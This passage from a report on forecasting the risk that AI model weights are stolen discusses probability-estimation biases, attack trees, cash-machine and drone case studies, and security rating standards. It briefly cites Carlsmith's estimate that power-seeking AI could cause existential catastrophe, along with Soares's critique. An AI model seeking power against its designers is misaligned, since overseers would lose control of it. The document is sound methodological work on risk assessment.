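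Given these results, experts who rate a vivid theft story as a whole will probably rate it too high. Suppose a report describes an intelligence service that is short of computing chips for training its own models, befriends an engineer online and copies the weights over a holiday weekend. The shortage explains why the service wants the weights, and the friendship explains how it gets in. Each detail makes the story more coherent but less probable. Experts may even rate it higher than a second group would rate theft by the same service using any method. If their error were as large as the forecasters', a route with a real chance of 10 per cent would be rated at 34 per cent, which moves it from 1 to 2 on RAND's scale. The effect may be smaller for events that are more likely than a diplomatic break.

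Estimating one part first can make people less likely to rate a combination above one of its parts. In another of the experiments, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had suffered a heart attack than for men who had suffered a heart attack. When students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, 31 per cent made this error. When the question instead asked for numbers out of 100 men rather than percentages, 25 per cent did, and with both changes 11 per cent did. This supports stage-based rating, which also makes people consider the parts before the combination. The experiment shows that answers became more consistent, but not that they became more accurate.

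Tversky and Kahneman also suggest why people overrate causal stories. They think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first judgment raises the second. If an expert thinks an intruder who has reached the storage would very probably get the weights out, that high estimate may raise the expert's rating of the whole route. In a stage-based rating, the expert estimates that conditional probability directly, so the method uses the judgment people find more natural.

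But they designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results don't show how common such errors are elsewhere. A security expert who rates a plainly worded route may overrate it much less.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying stage estimates can also cause the opposite error, an overall estimate that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Six equally likely stages give that result if the chance of surviving each is about 52 per cent. That doesn't sound unreasonable for any one stage, but Trump won the nomination.

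Yudkowsky complains that raters forget to assume the earlier stages succeeded, give each stage too low a probability, and leave out other ways of reaching the goal. He emphasizes the first mistake most in a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post about his argument. He suspects that Silver imagined the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates the following spring, instead of a Trump who had already got through the earlier stages and was therefore probably a stronger candidate than he had seemed. The same mistake made the naive product too low in the earlier example of weak and strong targets.

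The second mistake comes from a reluctance to state high probabilities. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 per cent chance of winning the nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, says this must have corresponded to something like an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention, which multiply to 72 per cent. A cautious forecaster who thought those figures overconfident might have said 70 per cent for each, lowering the result to 49 per cent. According to the article, people who have read research on overconfidence are at particular risk of this mistake.

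Silver's forecast is a good illustration but weak evidence of a general bias. Someone who makes fifty sound forecasts of 2 per cent should expect one of the events to happen. Market prices in March 2016 also reflected the results of many primaries, which Silver couldn't have known the previous August.

Splitting a route into more stages magnifies an error shared by all the stage estimates, in either direction. If an expert understates every stage's chance of success by 10 per cent, the product falls to 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of its true value over four stages, and to 48 per cent over seven. Overstating every stage by 10 per cent raises it to 146 and 195 per cent respectively. But an expert can't overstate a stage's chance by much if it is almost certain to succeed. If the real chance is 0.97, the highest possible estimate, 1, is only 3 per cent too high, while a cautious estimate of 0.85 is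 12 per cent too low.

The fallacy should therefore matter most for the strongest attackers. Suppose a panel scored four stages, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and gave an OC5 operation a 5 on RAND's scale every time. If the panel took each 5 as 90 per cent, the middle of the band, the product would be 66 per cent. If the real chance at each stage were 99 per cent, the operation would succeed 96 per cent of the time. For an amateur who has little chance at any stage, reluctance to state high probabilities makes no difference.

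A rater who wants a low answer can also get one by adding stages. *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Dividing a stage in two shouldn't change the rating for the route, because the two new probabilities should multiply to the old one. But an expert who gives every stage 90 per cent, however much of the route it covers, will rate a route at 66 per cent when it is split into four stages and 43 per cent when it is split into eight.

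### The dispute over Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, explains that he broke the catastrophe down into several enabling steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. The result was roughly 5 per cent, but a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. In a chain of six steps, a forecaster can double the product by raising each estimate by only an eighth.

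In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5 per cent but thinks that figure is much too low. One of his concerns is that Carlsmith's calculation treats catastrophe as something that needs a series of conditions, when it may be more natural to think of many separate ways it could happen.

This objection is strong because a cautious rater can make either outcome look unlikely. Suppose the rater gives 0.7 to each of six steps. If all six must happen for catastrophe to occur, multiplying them gives a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the six steps are instead things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe, the same calculation gives a 12 per cent chance of safety and an 88 per cent chance of catastrophe. At least one set of estimates must be badly wrong, but a reader who saw only one set would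 have no reason to object to a 0.7.

A panel rating weight theft can likewise list either what the attacker must do or what the company must prevent. Theft looks unlikely when the attacker must get through four moderately difficult stages, but likely when the company must block a dozen routes. An attack tree can represent both the stages and the routes. A panel that rates only one route and treats the result as the company's whole risk makes the mistake Soares describes.

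Defenders of splitting can answer that the fallacy comes from misusing the method. The chain rule is exact, so if the product is wrong, an estimate or the list of stages must be wrong. A rater may have treated an optional step as required, or estimated a later step without assuming that the earlier ones had already happened. Both mistakes have obvious corrections that don't require raters to stop multiplying.

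Splitting the estimate also helped the critics. Because Carlsmith published his steps, Soares could try to pinpoint where he disagreed. If Carlsmith had published just the final figure of 5 per cent, Soares could have said only that it was too low. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form for reviewers of Carlsmith's report, asks for rough probabilities even for loosely defined claims, on the grounds that rough numbers are better than words such as "plausible".

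The reply about misuse defends the formula better than it defends the ratings. If experts consistently estimate too low, a correct formula will consistently produce a rating that is too low. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that this happens when people multiply conditional probabilities, and its writer is 75 per cent confident that the post's claims are largely correct. That is one person's judgment rather than a measurement, and the few existing tests of multiplied forecasts can't settle the matter. Carlsmith's own question, whose deadline is 2070, can't settle it either.

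Both sides of the wider argument expect multiplying the stage estimates to give a lower figure than the overall rating. Psychologists who study the conjunction fallacy mostly blame the overall judgment, while Yudkowsky blames the stage estimates. He accepts that overall judgments can also be too high, and warns in *Conjunction Fallacy* that adding detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable. So if a panel rates a route at 30 per cent as a whole and at 8 per cent by stages, the gap does not show which figure to correct. In a game of chance, the probabilities of the parts are known, so the overall judgment must be wrong, but for weight theft either figure could be.

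### Routes that nobody listed

Raters also make errors before they estimate anything, when they decide what to include. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. A fault tree resembles an attack tree but covers failures that happen without an attacker. The trees in the study had four to eight main branches.

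In one version, experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch of a tree of possible causes. The full tree had seven branches: battery charge, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. A second group saw the tree with three of the main branches removed. Removing branches doesn't change why cars fail to start, so the cases from the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems".

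Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing from the tree. Adding detail had only small effects, but showing one branch as two made people think it more important. They measured only how people divided car-starting failures among its branches, not the probability that a car would fail to start, so the study can't show how much a missing route lowers a rating for weight theft. It does show that asking experts to look over a tree is a weak test of whether it is complete.

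Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to the "all other" branch. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure what belongs under which branch (ambiguity), or they may trust that the tree includes everything important (credibility). Credibility is a concern when experts start from a respected organisation's list of attack vectors, because they may assume it is complete even though the most secret state methods are the least likely to be on it.

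If a tree omits a way in, the rating can be too low for a single stage as well as for the company as a whole. Suppose there are three independent means of initial access, with chances of success of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and the tree omits the last. The chance that at least one works is 0.61, but the tree gives 0.44. If the chances for the later stages multiply to 0.14, the panel reports a 6 per cent chance of theft when the real chance is 8.5 per cent. Omitting an obstacle would instead make theft look too easy, so a panel that discovers its tree is incomplete can't know which way to adjust the rating until it knows what is missing.

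Holistic ratings can also miss routes, because an expert can't consciously account for a route they haven't thought of. But an expert judging the overall chance of theft may raise the estimate to allow for unknown methods, on the principle that determined attackers usually find a way. An attack tree includes that allowance only if someone adds a branch for it.

### How the list changes the ratings

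Adding the missing routes brings a different risk, because people tend to raise their estimates when they see an event described in more detail. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A, when B is the only alternative, is:

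P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where *s* is the support. A general description has at most as much support as the specific cases have in total, because naming the cases reminds people of evidence they would have overlooked.

Suppose "someone steals the weights" has a support of 2 and "nobody steals the weights" has a support of 8. The judged chance of theft is 2/10, or 20 per cent. If the question instead lists deceived employees, exposed passwords and bribed insiders, each with a support of 1, the chance rises to 3/11, or 27 per cent. If the question lists the company's defences instead, and this raises the support for "nobody" from 8 to 12, the chance falls to 2/14, or 14 per cent. Tversky and Koehler report experiments that confirm both effects. They also found that the sum of the parts exceeds the whole by less when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities.

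The theory doesn't hold in every case. It implies that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals above that in some judgments and below it in others. An expert who puts the chance of theft at 20 per cent might therefore put the chance that the defences hold at 70 or 90 per cent instead of 80.

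Support theory doesn't determine which of two inconsistent ratings is better. A higher total is an improvement if the new entries are real routes that the experts had forgotten, but not if they are new names for routes already on the list. Small overestimates can also accumulate across alternatives, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes as the mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy. If twenty independent and very exotic routes each have a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2 per cent. If an expert won't go below 2 per cent for any of them, the total becomes 33 per cent. Using 10 per cent for each, the middle of RAND's lowest band, would give 88 per cent.

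The way a list groups its entries matters even if every entry is correct. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied how people assign probabilities to a complete set of events, only one of which can happen. People's answers were biased towards equal probabilities for each event. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little.

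Suppose an expert is asked how a successful thief most likely got in, and the evidence alone suggests 60 per cent digital, 30 per cent insider and 10 per cent physical. If the expert's final answer gives 70 per cent weight to the evidence and 30 per cent to an equal split among the options on the form, the digital share is 52 per cent. If the form divides digital entry into four types and leaves the other two routes whole, the digital total rises to 62 per cent and the physical share falls from 17 to 12 per cent, although the evidence is the same.

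A single stage has only two outcomes, success and failure, so a bias towards equal shares would pull each estimate towards one half. If this bias also affects yes-or-no questions, it may explain much of the disagreement about splitting. The next table applies the earlier weights to a route with four equal stages.

| True chance of each stage | True chance of the route | Holistic rating | Stage-based rating |
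|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.32 | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.020 |

Splitting a route into stages makes the rating much less accurate for an easy route and much more accurate for a hard one. In the first two rows, the stage-based rating is far too low, as Yudkowsky would expect. In the last row, the holistic rating is about 15 times the true chance, while the stage-based rating is only about double. Splitting helps less when a single stage causes all the difficulty. With three stages at 0.95 and one at 0.02, the true chance is 1.7 per cent, the stage-based rating is 9 per cent and the holistic rating is 16 per cent.

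The weights are invented, and real experts may be less biased about a stage they know well than about a whole theft. But the pattern suggests that applying the same correction to every rating would be a mistake. When a panel rates a top state operation against weak defences, it should suspect that the product of its stage estimates is too low. When it rates amateurs against strong defences, it has more reason to distrust a high holistic rating.

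### Sources of error and how to find them

| Source of error | Usual effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A vivid story with causes and motives | Holistic rating of the route too high | Have a second group rate theft by the same attacker using any method. Its rating should not be lower. |
| A combination judged too close to its parts | Holistic rating too high for one route, too low for all routes together | Calculate both from the same expert's estimates, then discuss any gap. |
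| Estimates that ignore earlier success | Product usually too low | Tell the expert that the attacker has just completed the previous stage, and ask again. |
| Reluctance to give high probabilities | Product too low, especially for strong attackers | Merge two easy stages and ask for one estimate. It should equal the product of the two. |
| Reluctance to give low probabilities | Rating too high for hard stages, and for long lists of unlikely routes | Ask how many of 1,000 operations would succeed. |
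| An optional step treated as required | Product too low | Ask whether an attacker who skipped the step could still get the weights. |
| A missing route | Total for the company too low | Ask someone who hasn't seen the tree to list routes, then compare. |
| A missing obstacle | Product too high | Ask a tester to walk through the route and note everything that could stop the attacker. |
| One route listed under several names | Total too high | Ask whether one defence would block all of the entries in the same way. |
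| Uneven grouping of alternatives | Too much weight on the finely divided group | Give two groups of experts the same routes, grouped differently. |

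## What has attack-tree practice shown?

Security practitioners have put numbers on attack trees for cash machines, military drones and recorded hacking campaigns, but they have seldom checked the results against anything except expert opinion or data they had already used to adjust the tree. Labunets writes in a doctoral thesis that researchers have proposed many methods for assessing security risk more generally, but that few empirical evaluations show whether they work. The better-supported benefits of attack trees come from drawing them and arguing about them, neither of which requires accurate probabilities.

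### The cash-machine study

In *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, Fraile, Ford and colleagues modelled attacks on a cash machine at a petrol station. They used an attack-defence tree, which shows the defender's countermeasures as well as the attacker's steps. One of the four team members knew financial-services security and supplied most of the facts, another checked the model's quality, and two academics built the tree and did the calculations.

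They started from two 2015 industry reports that sorted incidents into types, such as ram raids and card skimming (copying a card's data with a hidden reader). The financial security expert then added more detailed steps and countermeasures, using security guidelines, trade publications and material from law enforcement agencies. At least two members checked every change.

As one check, the team wrote out the combinations of steps that the tree allowed. In an early version, the top node was an AND that required both a physical and a software attack, because most real attacks involve some of each. The resulting combinations included thieves using explosives and malware at the same time, so the team changed the node to an OR. The check matters because trees become too large to examine by eye. A single branch, in which a thief connects a device to the machine's computer, covered 900 routes.

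The financial security expert gave a first estimate for every leaf, and the others reviewed the estimates. For card skimming, the expert put the chance of installing a skimmer at 0.85 and the chance of then cloning the card at 1. Two countermeasures were in use, chip technology with a 0.2 chance of stopping the attack and contactless use of the machine with a 0.6 chance. A third was not yet installed, so it counted as 0. The chance that at least one countermeasure works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.68, and the chance of successful skimming is:

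0.85 × 1 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.272

The team used historical data and industry surveys to estimate the true figure at around 0.3. The calculated value's agreement with this figure is weak evidence that stage-based rating is accurate. Whenever the two differed greatly, the team redesigned the tree or changed the estimates and calculated again, so they were bound to end up close. A real test would have withheld the historical figure from the experts until they had finished.

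A correct total also doesn't show that the estimates behind it are correct. If the chance of installing a skimmer were 0.34 and the countermeasures together had only a 0.2 chance of working, the result would again be 0.272. The first set of numbers would imply that the bank's countermeasures stop two thirds of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and the second that they stop a fifth. The bank would want to know which is right before buying more countermeasures, but the historical rate is consistent with both.

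Fraile and colleagues also don't state what period the 0.3 covers. Criminals are more likely to skim cards at a given machine over ten years than over a month, but the period doesn't affect the chance that a skimmer works once installed. A rating of weight theft is ambiguous in the same way if it doesn't specify whether it covers one operation or one year.

### Data that fit the middle of the tree

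The team found that historical data were often available for a whole type of attack but not for its individual steps. For example, banks count skimming incidents but rarely record how often each way of hiding a camera works. The usual calculation can't use data on whole attacks, because it starts with a value for every leaf and works upwards.

*Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the analyst enters whatever is known at any level of the tree, and software searches for values that fit the whole tree. The tree's rules are fixed, so the probability of an AND node must equal the product of its parts' probabilities. The software may relax conditions based on data or expert comparisons, such as "cash trapping and card trapping are equally likely", if they conflict.

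Two programs for handling conflicting conditions were tried on an attack tree for cash-machine fraud, using figures described as illustrative. One program drops conditions until the rest agree, and the other changes the conflicting ones as little as possible. The table gives three solutions for the same tree.

| | Historical data only | With expert comparisons, one condition dropped | With expert comparisons, conditions adjusted |
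|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access to the machine | 0.0068 | 0.0093 | 0.0184 |
| Carrying out the fraud after access | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Stealing a card | 0.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0059 |
| Fraud as a whole | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 |

All three solutions give the same total, but their values for access differ by a factor of almost three. The data barely restricted the value for stealing a card, so the 0.5 in the first solution is hardly an estimate. It fell to 0.0078 once the experts added that thieves physically take cards no more often than they skim them. Buldas and colleagues argue that any consistent set of values is better than none, because an analyst needs a complete tree to explore "what if" questions. That is reasonable as long as the analyst remembers which values came from evidence and which are only possible values produced by the software.

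A consistent tree can also contain serious mistakes. The data describe 83 frauds at Lisbon's 300 machines over six years, which gives a yearly chance of 0.0461 per machine. Buldas and colleagues state this figure in their text but use 0.0046 in the calculation, apparently by mistake. The software still found solutions because nobody had supplied data on getting access to the machine, so it could lower the value for access to fit the wrong figure.

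The historical rates for the four types of fraud, 0.0172, 0.0150, 0.0094 and 0.0038, add up to 0.0454, almost the whole of 0.0461, so they seem to be rates of completed frauds. But in the tree, all four fall under a step whose value is multiplied by the chance of getting access to the machine. A completed fraud already includes getting access, so access seems to be counted twice. Multiplying RAND's scores along a route risks the same double counting. Anyone who adds incident data to a tree has to check which earlier steps the data already include.

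### How a known rate limits the stages

A developer could use the same idea without special software. In the earlier four-stage example, an expert rated initial access at 0.8, privilege escalation at 0.7 and reaching the storage at 0.5, which gives a 0.28 chance of completing all three stages. Suppose many exercises with hired testers show that the real chance for attackers of that strength is 0.14. Then at least one of the three estimates must be too high.

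The expert's ranges help locate the error. They were 0.7 to 0.9 for access, 0.6 to 0.8 for escalation and 0.3 to 0.7 for reaching the storage. If the first two ranges are right, the probability of reaching the storage must be between 0.14 / (0.9 × 0.8) and 0.14 / (0.7 × 0.6), or 0.19 to 0.33. Only 0.30 to 0.33 also falls within the expert's range for that stage. The exercises therefore move the estimate for reaching the storage to the bottom of its range and the other two towards the bottom of theirs.

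If the expert doubts all three ranges, they can't tell from the known rate how much to correct each estimate. Halving the third estimate, the chance of reaching the storage, to 0.25 would fit the data, but so would lowering all three by the same proportion, to 0.64, 0.56 and 0.40. With exfiltration still at 0.4, the rating for the whole route is 0.056 either way, but the choice affects the value of a new defence. If better protection would bring the chance of reaching the storage down to 0.2, it would lower the route's rating by a fifth if only the third estimate had been corrected, and by half if all three had. The exercises also give no information about exfiltration, because they stop at the storage.

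### Finding values for the leaves

In *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, an article in a journal on military testing, Bryant (2025) recommends taking leaf values from historical or design data where they exist, then from simple statistical models, and from direct expert estimates only as a last resort. He illustrates this with an invented drone.

Bryant bases his estimate of the chance that one of the drone's operators is a spy on 83 confirmed cases of insiders taking information from the US defence establishment between 1985 and 2017. Spread over a workforce of two to three million, that comes to about one person in a million. He assumes that nine out of ten spies escape detection, which raises the figure to one in 100,000, and multiplies by 200 operators to get 0.002.

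Anyone can check each step of this calculation and replace an assumption, which they can't do with a bare rating of "low". The calculation also shows how easily data can mislead. The 83 cases occurred over 33 years, so one in a million is roughly the chance per person *per year*. If the drone is in service for 20 years, the same reasoning gives about 0.04 instead of 0.002. The one-in-a-million rate is also an average for a whole workforce. An intelligence service that wants one particular system will concentrate on the few people who have access to it, so the average could be far too low for an OC5 operation against a few dozen engineers.

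The second source is a model built from experts' answers. Bryant used it to estimate the chance that an attacker who controls one component of the drone can successfully attack another. The estimate depends on the attacker's goal (five possible values), the component's robustness (three) and the quality of the engineering process (three), which makes 45 combinations. Cyber test experts estimated the chance of success for each combination, and Bryant used linear regression to turn their answers into a formula. An earlier version with more factors would have required 720 questions. Bryant cites research showing that such formulas generally outperform the experts whose judgments they summarise. A formula avoids people's inconsistency by applying the same weights every time, but it can't correct an error that all the experts share.

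Six of the values in the example were direct estimates, including a 7 per cent chance of gaining control of the ground station through a particular network. Bryant doesn't think such a figure is exact, and prefers a range, such as 1 to 15 per cent, that the expert is 90 per cent sure contains the true value. He favours numbers because people can discuss and test a figure like 7 per cent, whereas no test result can contradict a rating of "medium".

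Testing it would take many attempts. Twenty independent attempts would all fail about 23 per cent of the time if the true chance of success were 7 per cent, and about 82 per cent of the time if it were 1 per cent. Bryant therefore suggests comparing many predictions with many test results. He leaves validating the approach on real, complex systems to future research.

### Frequencies from recorded campaigns

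Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024), in *How hard can it be?*, look for leaf values in MITRE ATT&CK, which records real hacking campaigns along with the techniques the attackers used for each tactic. They calculate a technique's share of all the recorded uses for a tactic:

share = campaigns that used the technique for the tactic / all technique uses recorded for the tactic

Suppose one campaign used phishing for initial access, and another used both phishing and stolen passwords. Phishing accounts for two of the three recorded uses, so it has a share of 2/3, and stolen passwords have a share of 1/3.

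These shares are not the conditional probabilities that a stage-based rating requires. Both campaigns in the example used phishing, yet its share is only 2/3. More importantly, the records cover attacks that somebody discovered and made public, so they don't show how often phishing failed. Nicoletti and colleagues acknowledge that MITRE doesn't record success rates. How often attackers use a technique may not reflect how often it works, since they may favor one because it is easy to repeat and seldom use another that works nearly every time.

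Nicoletti and colleagues build a tree for each of 23 campaigns and multiply the shares along it under three readings of the records. The hard reading requires every recorded technique, and the easy reading requires only one technique per tactic. The default reading requires every technique, but only one of the variants listed under it. They take the negative logarithm of the product as a "security index", so a higher index means a less likely campaign. They also built trees by hand for two campaigns, Wocao and Dream Job.

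| Campaign | Easy | Default | Hard | Tree built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wocao | 24.5 | 184.0 | 317.5 | 207.6 |
| Dream Job | 26.5 | 129.0 | 192.1 | 180.3 |

Nicoletti and colleagues use the index only to compare campaigns and warn against reading it as a probability. Read that way, Wocao's default index of 184 would give a campaign that actually happened a probability with 79 zeros after the decimal point. The comparisons also depend on the tree. Wocao looks harder than Dream Job under the default and hard readings but easier under the easy one. Switching between the easy and hard readings reverses the order of 50 of the 253 pairs of campaigns.

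The index also tends to rise with the number of techniques on record, so a campaign that investigators documented thoroughly can look less likely than one with a brief report. For weight theft, the shares might help a panel decide which methods of entry to discuss first, since they indicate what attackers are known to do. They don't measure the chance that any of those methods would work against a particular developer.

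### Comparing a model with experts

CySeMoL, the Cyber Security Modeling Language, is an ambitious attempt to calculate the success of whole attacks from estimates for their steps. Teodor Sommestad, Mathias Ekstedt and Hannes Holm published a full account of it in 2013. A user describes an organisation's computers, networks and defences, and the software calculates how likely various attacks are to succeed. The modelled attacker is a professional penetration tester (someone hired to break into systems to find weaknesses) who has one week. The probabilities for individual steps come from published research and surveys of experts. Each depends on the defences present and on what the attacker has already achieved, so CySeMoL doesn't treat the steps as independent, unlike most attack-tree calculations.

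CySeMoL's developers tested its complete assessments with a version of the Turing test, in which judges compare a machine's work with people's work. They concluded that the assessments were about as reasonable as a security professional's.

*Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a thesis on CySeMoL's successor, used the same method on a small scale. Four security experts and the software each worked out attack paths through a modelled system. A fifth expert graded the five sets of paths after they were put into a standard format. With only one grader, the software would have a one-in-five chance of coming first if it were no better or worse than the experts, or if the grading were random.

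Even a larger test of this kind would measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the graders may share the errors of the experts who supplied the model's estimates. Grading paths also doesn't check their probabilities, since two models can list the same plausible paths but one can give them a 5 per cent chance and the other 50 per cent. Penetration testers who attacked the modelled system without having seen the predictions would provide stronger evidence.

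Agreement with professionals is still useful in practice, because it suggests that a company could use the software for routine assessments when it can't get an expert. The software will also give the same answer to the same input every time. Later work still uses expert judgment as the standard. In *Evaluating the Correctness of a Domain-Specific Threat Modeling Language*, Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues also use domain experts to check coreLang, a language for modelling IT systems and simulating attacks on them.

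### Rating schemes in industry

Product security standards mostly avoid probabilities and rate what an attack would require. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, calls this "attack potential". The evaluator gives an attack points for five factors and adds them up. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles, includes a similar scale as one possible method:

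| Factor | Points, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Time needed | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

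In the vehicle standard, a total of 0 to 13 points means that the attack's feasibility is high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The schemes differ in how they rate a route made up of several steps. A Common Criteria evaluator scores the attack as a whole. ISO/SAE 21434 likewise requires a feasibility rating for each attack path, and when several paths lead to the same harm, the analyst may use the highest rating. EVITA, a European vehicle-security research project that ran from 2008 to 2011, rated the individual steps of an attack tree. It converted each step's attack potential to a score from 1 to 5 and combined the scores with the rule described earlier, so an AND node took the score of its hardest part and an OR node took the score of its easiest.

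Scoring a route step by step can give a different result from scoring it as a whole, even when everyone agrees about the steps. Suppose a route has four steps in sequence, and each takes a proficient attacker a month, using restricted knowledge, an easy window of opportunity and standard equipment. On the vehicle scale, each step scores 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0, or 11, which means high feasibility. EVITA's rule gives the route the same rating as its hardest step, so the route's feasibility would also be high. Scored as a whole, the route takes four months, which raises the points for time from 4 to 17 and the total to 24, so its feasibility would be low.

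Attack potential fits RAND's attacker classes fairly well, because both describe people, time and resources. For example, a route requiring several experts for six months is clearly beyond an OC2 operation, which has one professional for several weeks. But the total score is a poor guide to how often an attacker who meets the requirements would succeed. As with the college ratings, an easy factor can also offset one that rules the attack out.

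Raters can also disagree about the points. ISO/SAE 21434 accepts a feasibility rating based on CVSS, the most widely used scoring system for software flaws. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found inconsistent scores on some criteria, even for common types of flaw. When 59 of the users rated the same flaws again, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings. CVSS defines its categories in detail, and a single flaw is much simpler than a route to model weights, so a fixed form with standard categories won't by itself make a panel's ratings consistent.

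### Benefits that don't depend on the numbers

Drawing a tree helps a team notice routes and mistakes. Fraile and colleagues found the impossible attack with explosives and malware before they had entered any probabilities. They also compared the tree with the industry's list of known attacks to look for gaps. They report that the diagram helped people from different professions discuss digital and physical attacks together. For weight theft, a tree could help storage engineers and the people who guard the building work on the same route.

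Estimating each stage separately can show where two experts disagree, even if the estimates are inaccurate, as long as both experts define the stages the same way. They can then spend their meeting on the stage they disagree about or commission a test of it.

Choosing defences depends more on the numbers, though often only on their order. Bryant calculates how much a small change in each leaf would change the total, and concludes that hardening the drone's ground station looks most promising. Errors in the estimates are less likely to change such a ranking when the differences are large. If one independent route has an estimated 20 per cent chance and another 2 per cent, the first is still more likely even if its estimate is three times too high and the other's is three times too low. If the estimates are 10 and 5 per cent, errors of a factor of one and a half in the same directions are enough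 to reverse the order.

Bryant's measure can't rank the stages of a single route, because a 1 per cent change in any stage's estimate changes the product of the estimates by 1 per cent. To choose which stage to defend, a developer has to know how much each available defence would lower its stage's estimate and what the defence would cost.

### What trees cost

The cash-machine tree took four people six days, and the owner of the case spent another ten days preparing documents and data. That is up to 34 person-days for what Fraile and colleagues call a relatively small case. The team spent much of the time learning the method, and later changes were much faster. They also had long discussions about where to put countermeasures that limit the damage without preventing the attack. They never found a satisfactory place for blocking a stolen bank card, for example, which doesn't stop the theft.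 An alarm that sounds after a copy of the weights has left the building would pose the same problem.

Attack trees soon become hard to read as they grow. Buldas and colleagues say that hand-drawn trees rarely have more than 100 nodes, because people can't follow larger ones. The general template that Nicoletti and colleagues generate from MITRE's records has about 800 nodes, so only software can manage it.

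Calculated results can look more exact than they are. The software in the cash-machine study displayed the chance of skimming as 0.27199999999999996, but it calculated this from leaf values that an expert had estimated to one or two digits. A reader may still take the rounded figure, 27 per cent, for a measurement.

A tree also describes a system at one moment. Fraile and colleagues note that the method doesn't capture how attackers and systems change, and that large trees are hard to return to after a long break. They recommend keeping earlier versions and adding notes to the tree. If an AI developer moved its weights to a new storage system, the change could invalidate the estimates for the last two stages, and a panel that hadn't recorded its reasons would have to start those estimates again.

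## What do stage-by-stage estimates and tests of AI-enabled attacks show?

A 2025 project estimated the success of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack stage by stage. Its experts disagreed less about an attacker's chance of completing a stage than about how many attackers there are or how much damage they do. The project did not compare its results with overall ratings. Tests in which AI systems attack simulated networks measure success rates, but those networks differ from an AI developer's.

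### Nine attack scenarios

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* in December 2025. It models nine attacks to estimate how much more harm attackers could do with AI's help. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Only the chance of success corresponds to a rating of a route to model weights. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and also intend it for other dangers from AI, such as biological weapons.

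| Attacker | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Fraudulent invoices after phishing | Small and medium-sized businesses |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | Organisations that hold valuable data |
| OC2 | Theft of passwords for resale | Small and medium-sized businesses |
| OC3 | Overloading a service until it fails | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized businesses |
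| OC3 | Ransomware | Large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Regional electricity supplier |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Multi-state electricity supplier |
| OC5 | Espionage | Large weapons and aerospace contractor |

SaferAI favoured attacks that are common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI, and weight theft isn't among them. It sorts attackers by RAND's classes but applies them to groups instead of single operations, so an OC3 actor is one whose best operations reach OC3.

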